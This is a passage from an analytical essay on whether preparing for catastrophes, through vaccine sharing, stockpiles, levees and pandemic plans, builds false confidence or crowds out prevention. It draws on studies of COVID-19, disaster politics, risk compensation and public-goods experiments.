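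A greater danger is that export bans spread, because each ban raises prices abroad and gives other exporters a reason to protect their own consumers. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted rice exports, and the world price roughly tripled within months even though the world's harvest had not failed. Prices fell after news that Japan might release imported rice from its reserves, which suggests that one country with a large stock can help stop a panic.

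Governments would find it harder to keep trade going after a nuclear war, when harvests really had failed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that cooperation suffers when communication is limited, trust has fallen and it is hard to see who is breaking an agreement. A nuclear war would probably cause all three problems. Researchers have hardly begun to study how to maintain trade under such conditions.

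A country can reduce its dependence on trade by storing grain and planning which crops to grow in a colder climate, but it also needs other goods, such as fuel and medicines. Boyd and Wilson rated New Zealand highly as a refuge from pandemics, and they and their colleagues have since studied its dependence on imports of both. New Zealand grows far more food than its people eat, but its farms rely on imported diesel, and its only oil refinery closed in 2022. Although it can close its borders without anyone's agreement, it cannot make other countries keep sending fuel.

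### Vaccine sharing

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners ran COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines and distribute them around the world. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main early supplier was based, largely stopped exporting vaccines in the spring of 2021 as its own cases surged.

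Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 worldwide in their first year of use. They calculated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people. Sharing too few doses therefore led to more deaths, but every dose that arrived could protect someone whether or not other countries shared theirs.

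Vaccine sharing requires relatively few actors to cooperate, mainly the manufacturers and the governments of the countries where they have factories. Agreement is therefore easier to reach than universal restraint. But because there are so few actors, one government can do great damage, as India did when it restricted exports.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to settle these matters before the next pandemic. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produced. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. If five manufacturers of equal size supplied the world and one stayed out, the shared supply would fall from 20% of world output to 16%. To take effect, the agreement needs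 ratification by sixty countries, fewer than a third of WHO's members.

However, countries cannot yet sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement because they must first complete an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them (WHO, 2026). They had hoped to finish it for the World Health Assembly in May but needed more time. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that a September meeting brought positions closer but ended without consensus. Negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases should take part.

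That same month, one of the agreement's original negotiators warned about the effects of delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). On 13 November, after another round of talks, member states reaffirmed their aim to complete the annex for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

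Negotiating the agreement is harder than operating it would be. Sixty countries could bring it into force, but negotiators want a text that nearly all WHO members can accept, so a few dissatisfied governments can delay everyone. In the meantime, smaller groups of countries can still make their own contracts with manufacturers.

The annex would also require countries to share samples and genetic sequences quickly. Fast sharing depends first on the country where an outbreak begins. If that country withheld a virus, researchers elsewhere might have to wait until infected travellers reached them. They would lose time, but they could still make a vaccine.

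### Whether voters reward preparation

Even preparation that one government can carry out alone needs political support. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward governments for preparing. They compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in most of the roughly 3,100 US counties, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote for the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

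Voters ignored preparedness even though it was effective. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, with later benefits discounted. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Even preparedness projects that started and finished within a single presidential term won no votes, so the problem doesn't seem to be that the benefits come too late for a president to take credit. Healy and Malhotra found more support for the idea that voters reward money they receive directly. Relief payments to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Most preparedness spending also goes to shared purposes, as a public stockpile would. It is less clear whether voters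 would reward a government that sent a respirator to every home, because Healy and Malhotra's estimate for preparedness payments to individuals was so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as that of relief payments.

Voters may also have failed to notice the spending, which came to less than a dollar per American per year. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, take this possibility seriously and dispute the view that the public does not want preparation. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They use "prevention" mainly to mean preparation, such as flood barriers and warning systems.

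In the 2021 survey, 69% of respondents wanted the government to put such measures ahead of relief, while 20% preferred relief. Gilens and colleagues also asked about hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more disaster spending. The governors gained 3.3 times as much support from spending before disasters as from spending on relief. The preference for acting beforehand was still strong in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent in the news.

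The survey's wording probably increased support. Gilens and colleagues told respondents that the government would spend money "to prevent a future disaster", which most preparation cannot do. They also discuss an earlier survey that asked people to divide $100 million between "preparing for disasters" and relief, in which the median respondent gave $48 million to preparation. That is a much larger share than the government gives it, but it does not show a preference for preparation over relief.

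Real votes provide some further evidence. Gilens and colleagues found eleven statewide referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had put on general-election ballots and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all legislature-referred measures on general-election ballots, on any subject, in a similar period. If one more had failed, the rate would have been 73%, so these votes show that preparation can win public support but not that it is unusually popular.

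Politicians may underestimate that support. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, who wrote the survey paper with Gilens and Mendelberg, says a backlash is unlikely if projects are not wasteful, both parties support them and officials explain why the projects are needed.

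Voters may support preparation when asked about it but fail to reward it because they do not know it has happened. If so, governments could gain more from preparation by publicising it. This may be harder for an engineered pandemic than for floods and storms, which voters have seen before.

These studies compare preparation with relief, so they do not show whether preparation is politically easier than prevention. In the Richmond Fed's *Dealing with Disasters*, Barrett says that people tend to resist strong measures before a crisis and accept them afterwards, and that a global threat requires convincing the whole world. A country that wants to build a stockpile has to overcome that resistance only at home.

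## How preparation can create false confidence

False confidence and moral hazard can both lead people to take more risk, but false confidence is more dangerous because only then do people overestimate how well a preparation works. Suppose officials believe that a stockpile would cut the harm from a pandemic by 90%, and they relax laboratory rules enough to make a pandemic three times as likely. If they are right, expected harm still falls by 70%, which passes the break-even test. If the stockpile cuts harm by only 30%, expected harm more than doubles.

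### Plans that only reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for disaster plans that reassure people but are not workable. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke argued that organisations use such plans to convince others that dangerous systems are safe and that experts are in charge. Guillén's (2001) review of the book describes a US Postal Service plan for nuclear war that set out who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. Members of Congress who examined the plan in the early 1980s asked which survivors would be writing letters or paying bills, and who would be left to read them.

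The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 tested one such plan. Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaskan pipeline for seven oil companies, had planned for a spill of 200,000 barrels in Prince William Sound. Clarke (1989) showed in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* that the plan assumed light winds, low seas, good visibility, flawless communication and perfect coordination between agencies. Under the plan, crews would recover half the oil at sea, and only 5% would remain in the environment.

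The tanker spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. The barge used to carry floating barriers was empty at the time, and crews did not surround the ship with them until about 35 hours after it ran aground. They had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant and needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour had made it unsafe for boats or aircraft to approach.

The people responsible for safety had also become less careful. In the early 1980s, Alyeska gave the members of its dedicated spill team other main duties. The Coast Guard reduced its ability to monitor ships in the area, and state regulators approved Alyeska's plan without developing their own. Clarke suggests that twelve years without a catastrophic pipeline spill may have created a false sense of security, so the plan was probably not its only cause.

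Guillén criticises *Mission Improbable* for wavering over whether fantasy documents have no effect or add to the danger. He suspects they add to it, because staff who believe in a plan may become less vigilant and neglect prevention. The Alaskan case is consistent with this but cannot prove it. Guillén also notes that Clarke described several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm, so the argument applies to unworkable plans, not to planning in general.

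Copying existing plans makes unworkable ones easier to produce. Guillén explains that electricity companies based their plans for nuclear accidents on ones that had worked for storms and floods. When the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP's spill plan for the region listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there.

### The Global Health Security Index

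The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, gives 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. In February 2020, President Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a press conference about the new coronavirus. The United States and the United Kingdom both went on to have high death tolls, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had one of the lowest death rates.

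Early studies found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index tended to report more COVID‑19 deaths. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, twelve of which examined mortality. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three linked them to fewer, and three found no significant link. One study counts twice because the link reversed as the pandemic went on. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a similar reversal in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

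The early comparisons were unfair to well-prepared countries, which count their dead more completely and tend to have older populations, whom COVID-19 was more likely to kill. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for each problem in turn. At 300 days after a country's first case, a preparedness score ten points higher was associated with a 3% higher rate of reported deaths. Correcting for missing deaths changed this to a 7% lower death rate, and also correcting for age changed it to 10% lower. Only the last difference was near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

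*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) made the same two corrections for 183 countries. It took each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and divided them by the number the country would have had if each of its age groups had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The average ratio was 1.79. Among countries with similar incomes, each five extra points on the index was associated with a ratio about 0.21 lower. Several of the researchers had worked on the index.

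Ledesma and colleagues found that the index predicted excess deaths when they used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but the link disappeared when they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. A more recent analysis by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, also found that the index predicted deaths, but it used data from a project run by the same institute, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

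Boyd and colleagues analysed islands separately from other countries. A non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. Among islands, which included the United Kingdom, the score did not predict excess deaths. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because many could close their borders effectively.

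Wealth explains much of the remaining link between preparedness scores and mortality. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used recorded deaths in 59 countries and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found no consistent link between US states' preparedness scores and their deaths in 2020.

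The index therefore seems to capture the difference between well-equipped and poorly equipped countries, but it is little help in predicting which of two rich countries will do better. Among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied, the United States had only the 41st-lowest death ratio. The part of the index that best predicted deaths was the "risk environment", which includes effective government, inequality and public trust. It was also the only part whose link with deaths held when the researchers used estimates from a different source. A government that treated a first-place ranking as evidence of safety was relying on laboratories and plans to make up for weaknesses in how the country would use them.

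### The UK's plan for an influenza pandemic

British officials were also confident. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that a government review a year before the pandemic had praised the country's "world-leading capabilities", and that England's deputy chief medical officer called the country an "international exemplar" in an early press conference. But Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, found in its first report, *Module 1 report* (2024), that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

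The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Its 2019 risk assessment included an influenza pandemic that might kill about 820,000 people, but its scenario for a new infectious disease involved only about 2,000 cases and 200 deaths. COVID-19, a new disease, has killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, a scale that planners had expected only from influenza.

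Planning for influenza affected what the government thought it could do. Planners wrote in the 2011 strategy that stopping a new influenza virus from spreading would be impossible and that trying would waste resources, so they concentrated on coping with large numbers of sick and dead people. Hallett criticised the lack of a test, trace and isolate system that officials could expand in an emergency. According to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*, Japan and South Korea used such measures quickly and on a large scale, and the measures might have spared the United Kingdom a lockdown. The government virtually abandoned its strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

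False confidence was only one of the causes. Hallett also blamed an overly complex system of responsible bodies, health services already near or beyond capacity, and advice that suffered from groupthink. Some of these problems would have caused trouble even if every minister had known how weak the preparations were. But ministers who believed the country was among the best prepared had less reason to question the advice they received, and Hallett found they did not question it enough.

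The inquiry made ten recommendations, including a national pandemic exercise and an independent statutory body to advise the government on its preparations. In January 2025 the government promised the exercise but did not commit to the independent body. In the autumn of 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation the country had held, which followed an imaginary outbreak of a disease other than influenza from its emergence. The exercise tested decisions about containing an outbreak as well as coping with one, which addresses the main fault in the 2011 strategy. Its value will depend on what the government changes as a result.

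### Building behind levees

Flood defences provide better measurements of how people respond to protection. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that levees and dams encouraged people to settle on land that could still flood. A levee stops the small floods that would remind them of the danger, and when a flood overtops it, there is more to destroy. Researchers call this the levee effect.

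Ding, Lin and colleagues measured the levee effect, in which levees encourage development on floodplains, across the United States in *Reversal of the Levee Effect Towards Sustainable Floodplain Management* (2023). After a levee was built, the growth of built-up land on the floodplain accelerated by 62%, compared with 29% in the surrounding county. Levees may not have caused all of the difference, because governments tend to build them where they expect towns to grow.

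Growth was part of the justification for the New Orleans levees. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) reports that new development accounted for 79% of the expected benefits of the system Congress authorised in 1965, and protecting existing buildings for only 21%. After work began, Jefferson Parish added 47,000 homes and Orleans Parish 29,000. When the levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 80% of New Orleans flooded. An investigation for the Army Corps of Engineers put direct property losses in the area at more than $20 billion.

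A levee can lower the average loss from floods and still make the worst disaster worse if people build more houses behind it. Suppose floods destroy all 1,000 houses on a plain once every twenty years, and a levee reduces this to once a century. The expected loss falls from 50 houses a year to 10. If the number of houses then doubles, the expected loss rises to 20 a year, and it would return to 50 only with 5,000 houses. But with 2,000 houses, each flood that gets past the levee destroys twice as many as before. This matters if a town can recover from several small floods but not from one very large one.

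Both false confidence and moral hazard contribute to the levee effect. Someone who understands the remaining risk may still reasonably buy a cheap house near work. But Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood Risk Perception in Lands "Protected" by 100-Year Levees*, surveyed a new housing development in Stockton, California, and found that the residents, though mostly well educated, did not understand their risk of flooding. The term "100-year" may mislead people, because a "100-year" flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, and so about a 26% chance of happening at least once during a thirty-year mortgage.

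Government rules add to the effect. In the United States, land behind an accredited levee generally falls outside the zone where borrowers must buy flood insurance and builders must follow floodplain rules. Governments can therefore limit the effect without removing the levees. Burby found that insured flood losses per person were lower in states that required local governments to plan land use.

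### Seat belts, masks and vaccines

Risk compensation is the tendency to behave less carefully when better protected. The best-known claim about it is the economist Sam Peltzman's argument in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that safety devices in American cars had not reduced total road deaths. In his account, fewer people died inside cars, but drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians.

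Later evidence does not support the claim that careless driving by people wearing seat belts fully cancels the belts' benefit. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states as seat-belt use rose at different times. If belts made people drive carelessly, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, since belts do not protect them. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in these deaths. Total deaths fell, though by less than the government had estimated.

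Compensation can still be large. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich followed a taxi fleet in which some cars had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and observers riding as passengers recorded riskier driving in them. Hedlund (2000), in *Risky Business*, suggested that results differ because people are more likely to compensate when they notice the protection, when it affects how they do something, when they gain by taking more risk, and when they are free to do so. A taxi driver can feel the better brakes and saves time by driving faster, whereas a seat belt doesn't change how the car handles.

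During the COVID-19 pandemic, some health officials feared that people in masks would neglect other precautions. *Is Risk Compensation Threatening Public Health in the Covid-19 Pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) reviewed six earlier experiments with more than 2,000 households. People asked to wear masks did not wash their hands less, and in two of the experiments they reported washing them more. None of the experiments measured whether people kept their distance from others.

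*Risk Compensation and Face Mask Mandates During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Yan et al., 2021) used location data from mobile devices to estimate that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after their state ordered them to wear masks. If someone already spent six hours a day away from home, an extra 24 minutes would add about 7% to their time exposed to others. Masks would need to reduce infections by only about 6% to offset that. They would need to reduce infections by more if people spent the extra time in restaurants, where they take their masks off, and people did visit restaurants more.

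Vaccination seems to have had even less effect on caution. Wright, Steptoe and colleagues (2022), in *Do People Reduce Compliance with COVID-19 Guidelines Following Vaccination?*, tracked British adults and compared vaccinated people with similar people who had not yet had a dose. They found little evidence that vaccinated people followed the rules less. Officials were advising vaccinated people to remain careful at the time, which may have helped.

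This is mildly reassuring for an engineered pandemic. Most people would neither notice a stock of respirators in a warehouse nor find their daily lives easier because of it, so by Hedlund's criteria they have little reason to compensate by taking more risks. The exceptions would be the few people who know about the stock and gain from looser rules, such as the head of a laboratory that wants to do dangerous research or an official under pressure to approve it. Experiments with drivers and mask-wearers reveal little about how such people would behave, and they don't show whether voters support prevention less when preparation is on offer.

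### Keeping confidence accurate

Confidence in a preparation is less likely to mislead if people have tested it under realistic conditions. Clarke contrasted Alyeska's plan with the simulators in which pilots and nuclear operators practise for emergencies. Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence that practice helps. *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (Draycott et al., 2008) examined births in which a baby's shoulder becomes stuck, a rare emergency that can injure the baby's nerves. A hospital in Bristol had its midwives and doctors rehearse the emergency on a mannequin. The share of these births in which the baby was injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The study compared one hospital before and after the training, so other changes may have contributed.

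In December 2019, South Korea's disease control agency ran an exercise in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia, and used it to work out how to test for a new coronavirus. The country found its first COVID-19 case about a month later. The exercise was not the only reason for its fast response, because the country had also learned from an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in 2015.

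Ledesma and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a country's score for exercising its plans and its deaths from COVID-19. The British experience suggests that one reason may be that governments don't always fix the problems an exercise reveals. The report on Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of an influenza pandemic, concluded that the country could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe one. By June 2020, the government had completed action on only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons. It did not publish the report until that October, so for four years voters and most politicians could not know that the findings contradicted claims of world-leading preparations.

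Requiring organisations to publish their failures can change how they behave. From 1998, American water suppliers had to report to their customers each year on any breaches of drinking-water standards, and the larger ones had to mail the reports to every household. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that mailing the reports cut violations by 30% to 44%. A government that had to publish the results of its pandemic exercises might feel similar pressure, although the public rarely thinks about pandemics, while customers can complain about their water every day. Hallett recommended publishing the findings of each national exercise within three months.

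Reports can become fantasy documents. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that authorities often produce "lessons learned" reports after a disaster to prove they have done something, and that it is hard to tell whether anyone has learned from them. A later test that repeats the conditions of the failure is better evidence of learning than a list of completed actions.

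It also matters who does the testing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that compared two ways of checking factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories began to pollute less. Factory emissions are easier to measure than readiness for a pandemic, but a health ministry that judges its own exercises has a similar conflict of interest.

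An independent test can still mislead if the scenario is too mild. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority announced that the bank Dexia had passed its stress test. Less than three months later, Dexia needed a government rescue after losing access to the short-term loans it depended on. The test had examined whether banks could absorb losses, but not whether they could keep borrowing.

Authorities may hesitate to state the limits of their preparations for fear of losing public trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested a similar fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. When figures came with a numerical range, readers recognised the uncertainty but trusted the figures only slightly less. Vaguer verbal warnings reduced trust more.

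The limits of a claim also have to be as prominent as the claim itself. The first Global Health Security Index stated that no country was fully prepared, and it ranked the United States 175th for access to health care. The chart that Trump held up showed neither fact. A city with a stock of respirators could announce how many workers the stock covers and for how long, which kinds of pathogen the filters would not stop, and when staff last practised handing out the respirators.

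## Whether preparation crowds out prevention

Preparation can weaken prevention even when everyone knows exactly how well the preparation works. Actors who can protect themselves have less reason to help prevent a catastrophe. Money and political attention are limited, so a stockpile may draw them away from inspections. Voters who learn about a backup may also push less for prevention.

When some actors protect themselves, they may stop contributing to prevention, which can harm those who have not prepared. Suppose ten countries would each lose $100 billion in a pandemic, and a shared programme costing $6 billion a year lowers the yearly chance of one from 3% to 2%. Each country pays $0.6 billion a year and avoids an average of $1 billion in losses. Five countries then build stockpiles that halve their own losses. The programme is now worth only $0.5 billion a year to each of them, so they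 stop paying. The other five would have to pay $1.2 billion each, which is more than they gain, so the programme ends.

Each of the five countries with stockpiles now expects to lose $1.5 billion a year, down from $2 billion, while each of the five without stockpiles expects to lose $3 billion, up from $2 billion. The programme was still worth keeping, since it would have averted $7.5 billion of losses a year across the ten countries.

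Crowding out is sometimes sensible budgeting. If all ten countries had stockpiles, the programme would avert only $5 billion a year and cost $6 billion. Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, reach a similar result with a model in which private insurance lowers spending on shared protection even when a planner chooses the best level for everyone. In the model, free-riding, in which people rely on others to contribute, always has a larger effect than insurance. But the model covers risks such as burglary, which strike people independently, so it applies only loosely to a catastrophe that strikes everyone at once.

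### Experiments with private and shared solutions

In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (2020), Gross, Veistola and colleagues tested how people choose between protecting themselves and protecting their group. They put 200 participants into 50 groups of four. In each round, a group had 360 units and faced a problem that would wipe out whatever its members kept. The members could save everyone's remaining units by spending a total of 180 on a shared solution, or a member could buy a private solution that saved only that member's units. The private solution cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 units, with ten rounds at each price, and was unavailable for another ten rounds.

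In half the groups, each member had 90 units. In the others, two members had 120 and two had 60.

When private solutions weren't available, 78% of groups solved the problem together, and equal and unequal groups did about equally well. Cooperation declined as private solutions became cheaper. When a private solution cost 45 units, none of the equal groups built the shared solution, but 93% of their members protected themselves. Still, more people were protected than when groups had to cooperate, and four private solutions cost 180 units, the same as the shared one.

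The waste comes at higher prices.

| Private price | Cost if all four buy | Extra cost compared with the shared solution | Can a member with 60 units afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 180 | 0 | Yes |
| 55 | 220 | 40 | Yes |
| 65 | 260 | 80 | No |
| 75 | 300 | 120 | No |

If the two richer members of an unequal group protect themselves and contribute nothing, the poorer two have only 120 units between them and cannot build the shared solution. When private protection costs 65 or 75 units, they cannot afford that either.

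Unequal groups did worse than equal ones even when a private solution cost 45 units, which everyone could afford. About 26% of unequal groups built the shared solution, and 55% of their members bought private ones. At least 19% of members were therefore unprotected, compared with 7% in equal groups. Whenever private solutions were available, poorer members were the most likely to lose everything, although they put most of their units towards the shared solution. Richer members tended to withdraw their support when poorer members contributed less, which pushed poorer members to contribute more at the two highest prices.

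*Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) reports an earlier study with 160 participants in groups of four. The shared solution cost each group 160 units, or 40 per member, and a private solution cost each member between 40 and 80. When the private solution cost 80 units, 80% of members solved the problem together, but when it cost 40, 99% solved it alone. Groups wasted the most at prices in between, when some members bought private solutions while others paid into the shared fund. On average, groups chose the shared solution only when a private one cost more than about 1.7 times a member's fair share, or 68 units.

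Selfishness does not fully explain these choices, since Gross and De Dreu found no relation between participants' willingness to give up money to help a stranger and how much they spent on private solutions. People may protect themselves because they fear the group will fail. In the 2020 experiment, however, richer members who cared less about others contributed less to the shared solution, so poorer members depended partly on the generosity of others in their group.

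Both studies used Dutch samples. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar game with 7,504 students. Each group had two players with 120 units and two with 80. Over ten rounds, they could pay for a shared solution costing 160 units, private ones costing 60, or both. In every country, richer players were more likely than poorer ones to buy private solutions. The overall rates were 62% for richer players and 32% for poorer ones. It made no difference whether players had earned their wealth in a test or won it in a lottery.

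About 61% of groups built the shared solution, but in four-fifths of those groups at least one player had also bought a private one. A group would have kept 240 units if its members had paid only for the shared solution, and 160 if they had all bought private ones. The average group kept 86. Failing to agree on either approach therefore left groups worse off, on average, than if everyone had chosen private protection. About 16% of poorer players ended up with no protection, compared with 6% of richer ones.

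Malthouse and colleagues did not run a version without private solutions, so their results cannot show how many more groups would have cooperated without them. The evidence that private solutions reduce cooperation comes mainly from the smaller Dutch experiments.

These games also differ from preventing an engineered pandemic. A private solution in the games protects only its buyer, whereas a respirator that filters exhaled breath also protects the people nearby. As the British Psychological Society notes in a summary, people outside the laboratory pay taxes for public services even if they use private ones. Likewise, a government can keep funding inspections after buying respirators.

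The effect of crowding out also depends on who stops contributing to prevention. A cult that wants to start a pandemic never contributed, so a city's stockpile of respirators can't make it contribute less. Crowding out threatens the work that governments and companies pay for, such as laboratory inspections and the screening of DNA orders. If well-protected countries lose interest in this work, countries without stockpiles will face more danger and have less protection against it.

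### Ways to keep groups cooperating

One remedy is to ban private solutions. In *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality* (2020), groups could vote for such a ban. They overwhelmingly did so, and cooperation then rose and inequality fell. Support for the ban weakened as private solutions became cheaper and therefore more tempting. This remedy would also be harmful in pandemics, because banning respirators would leave everyone exposed if prevention failed.

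Gross and De Dreu also let members punish one another after each round, by paying one unit to reduce another member's earnings by three. The shared solution became more common, but groups ended up poorer overall. Members who had paid more than their share punished those who protected themselves, and were punished in return. Informal punishment could cause similar trouble between countries. A government sanctioned for building shelters might well retaliate instead of contributing more to prevention.

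Handing the decision to an outsider might work better, but those who benefit from the existing arrangement may refuse. In the 2020 experiment, groups could vote to let a participant from outside the group decide for them. Outsiders chose the shared solution more often than groups did and asked richer members to pay more towards it. In unequal groups, 51% of poorer members wanted an outsider to decide, compared with 37% of richer ones. Groups handed over the decision only 30% of the time.

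Trust looks more promising. In *The effect of trusting contexts in social dilemmas*, Lo Iacono, Sonmez and Fairbrother put 371 people into 70 groups, which first played a game that either rewarded or discouraged trust, then chose between private and shared solutions. Groups whose members had learned to trust one another were about 34 percentage points more likely to build the shared solution and wasted 57 fewer units on average. They free-rode no more than the other groups. The groups behaved similarly at first, but from the third round, people in the low-trust groups increasingly protected themselves.

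The experiment in 34 countries suggests that the first contributions matter too. Each extra unit a group contributed in the first round was associated with 11% higher odds of building the shared solution, and each additional player who tended to match the others' contributions with 56% higher odds. These correlations do not prove that early contributions cause success, since cooperative groups may simply start generously. But they fit the evidence that growing groups cooperate better when newcomers know they are joining a successful group. A group of countries might therefore do better to establish its shared programme before its richest members build their own stockpiles.

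### Cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate

Climate policy has faced the same dispute for decades. Cutting emissions, which climate researchers call mitigation, is prevention, and adaptation, such as building sea walls, is preparation. When one country cuts its emissions, every country benefits, while a sea wall protects only the people behind it.

Economists have studied this choice in a one-shot game where players could spend money on mitigation for everyone or adaptation for themselves. Players who faced a much more damaging disaster did not spend significantly more or less on mitigation than the others. Trust appeared to be an important influence on cooperation, as it was in the experiment by Lo Iacono and colleagues. Because every player could adapt, the game does not show what they would have done without that option.

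The cost of adaptation could even encourage people to cut emissions. *Using adaptation insurance to incentivize climate-change mitigation* (Doncaster, Tavoni and Dyke, 2017) proposes making every household buy insurance against climate disasters. Households could also choose to contribute to a fund for cutting emissions. As the fund grows, everyone's premium falls in proportion, reaching zero if the fund meets its target. Households would see the future cost of inaction in each year's bills.

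Doncaster and colleagues use a British target of £1.3 billion a year, or about £49 for each of 26.4 million households. Let C be that amount per household, P the premium before any discount, and k the contribution the scheme asks for, with P and k measured in multiples of C. In their model, the share of households that refuse to contribute settles at k/P once the fund meets its target. The rest pay k each, so the fund meets its target when

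k(1 − k/P) = 1

This equation has a solution only if P is at least 4, so the premium must be at least four times the target per household. For British households, the minimum premium is about £197 a year. At that premium, the model predicts that half of them would contribute about £98 each and the rest would contribute nothing.

However, purely self-interested households would probably not behave this way. A household that paid £98 into a £1.3 billion fund would lower its premium by a tiny fraction of a penny. The contribution would pay for itself only if the household's premium were larger than the whole target. The model avoids this problem by giving a household that contributes a much larger discount than its own money could earn, even when others refuse to contribute. The scheme makes more sense for a large country whose adaptation bill exceeds the cost of the whole mitigation programme.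 Insurers could tie each household's discount to what it had paid.

Whether the insurance is compulsory also matters. Doncaster and colleagues note that optional insurance can undermine cooperation in games of this kind, because players buy it instead of contributing. In their scheme, everyone must pay the premium, so everyone wants it to be lower.

### Surveys about geoengineering and carbon removal

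Researchers have also tested whether learning about a backup lowers people's support for cutting emissions. Many of these studies concern carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, or solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space. Both differ somewhat from adaptation, because carbon removal reduces the cause of warming and solar geoengineering would affect every country. But with both, critics worry that people will see less need to cut emissions if something else can limit the damage.

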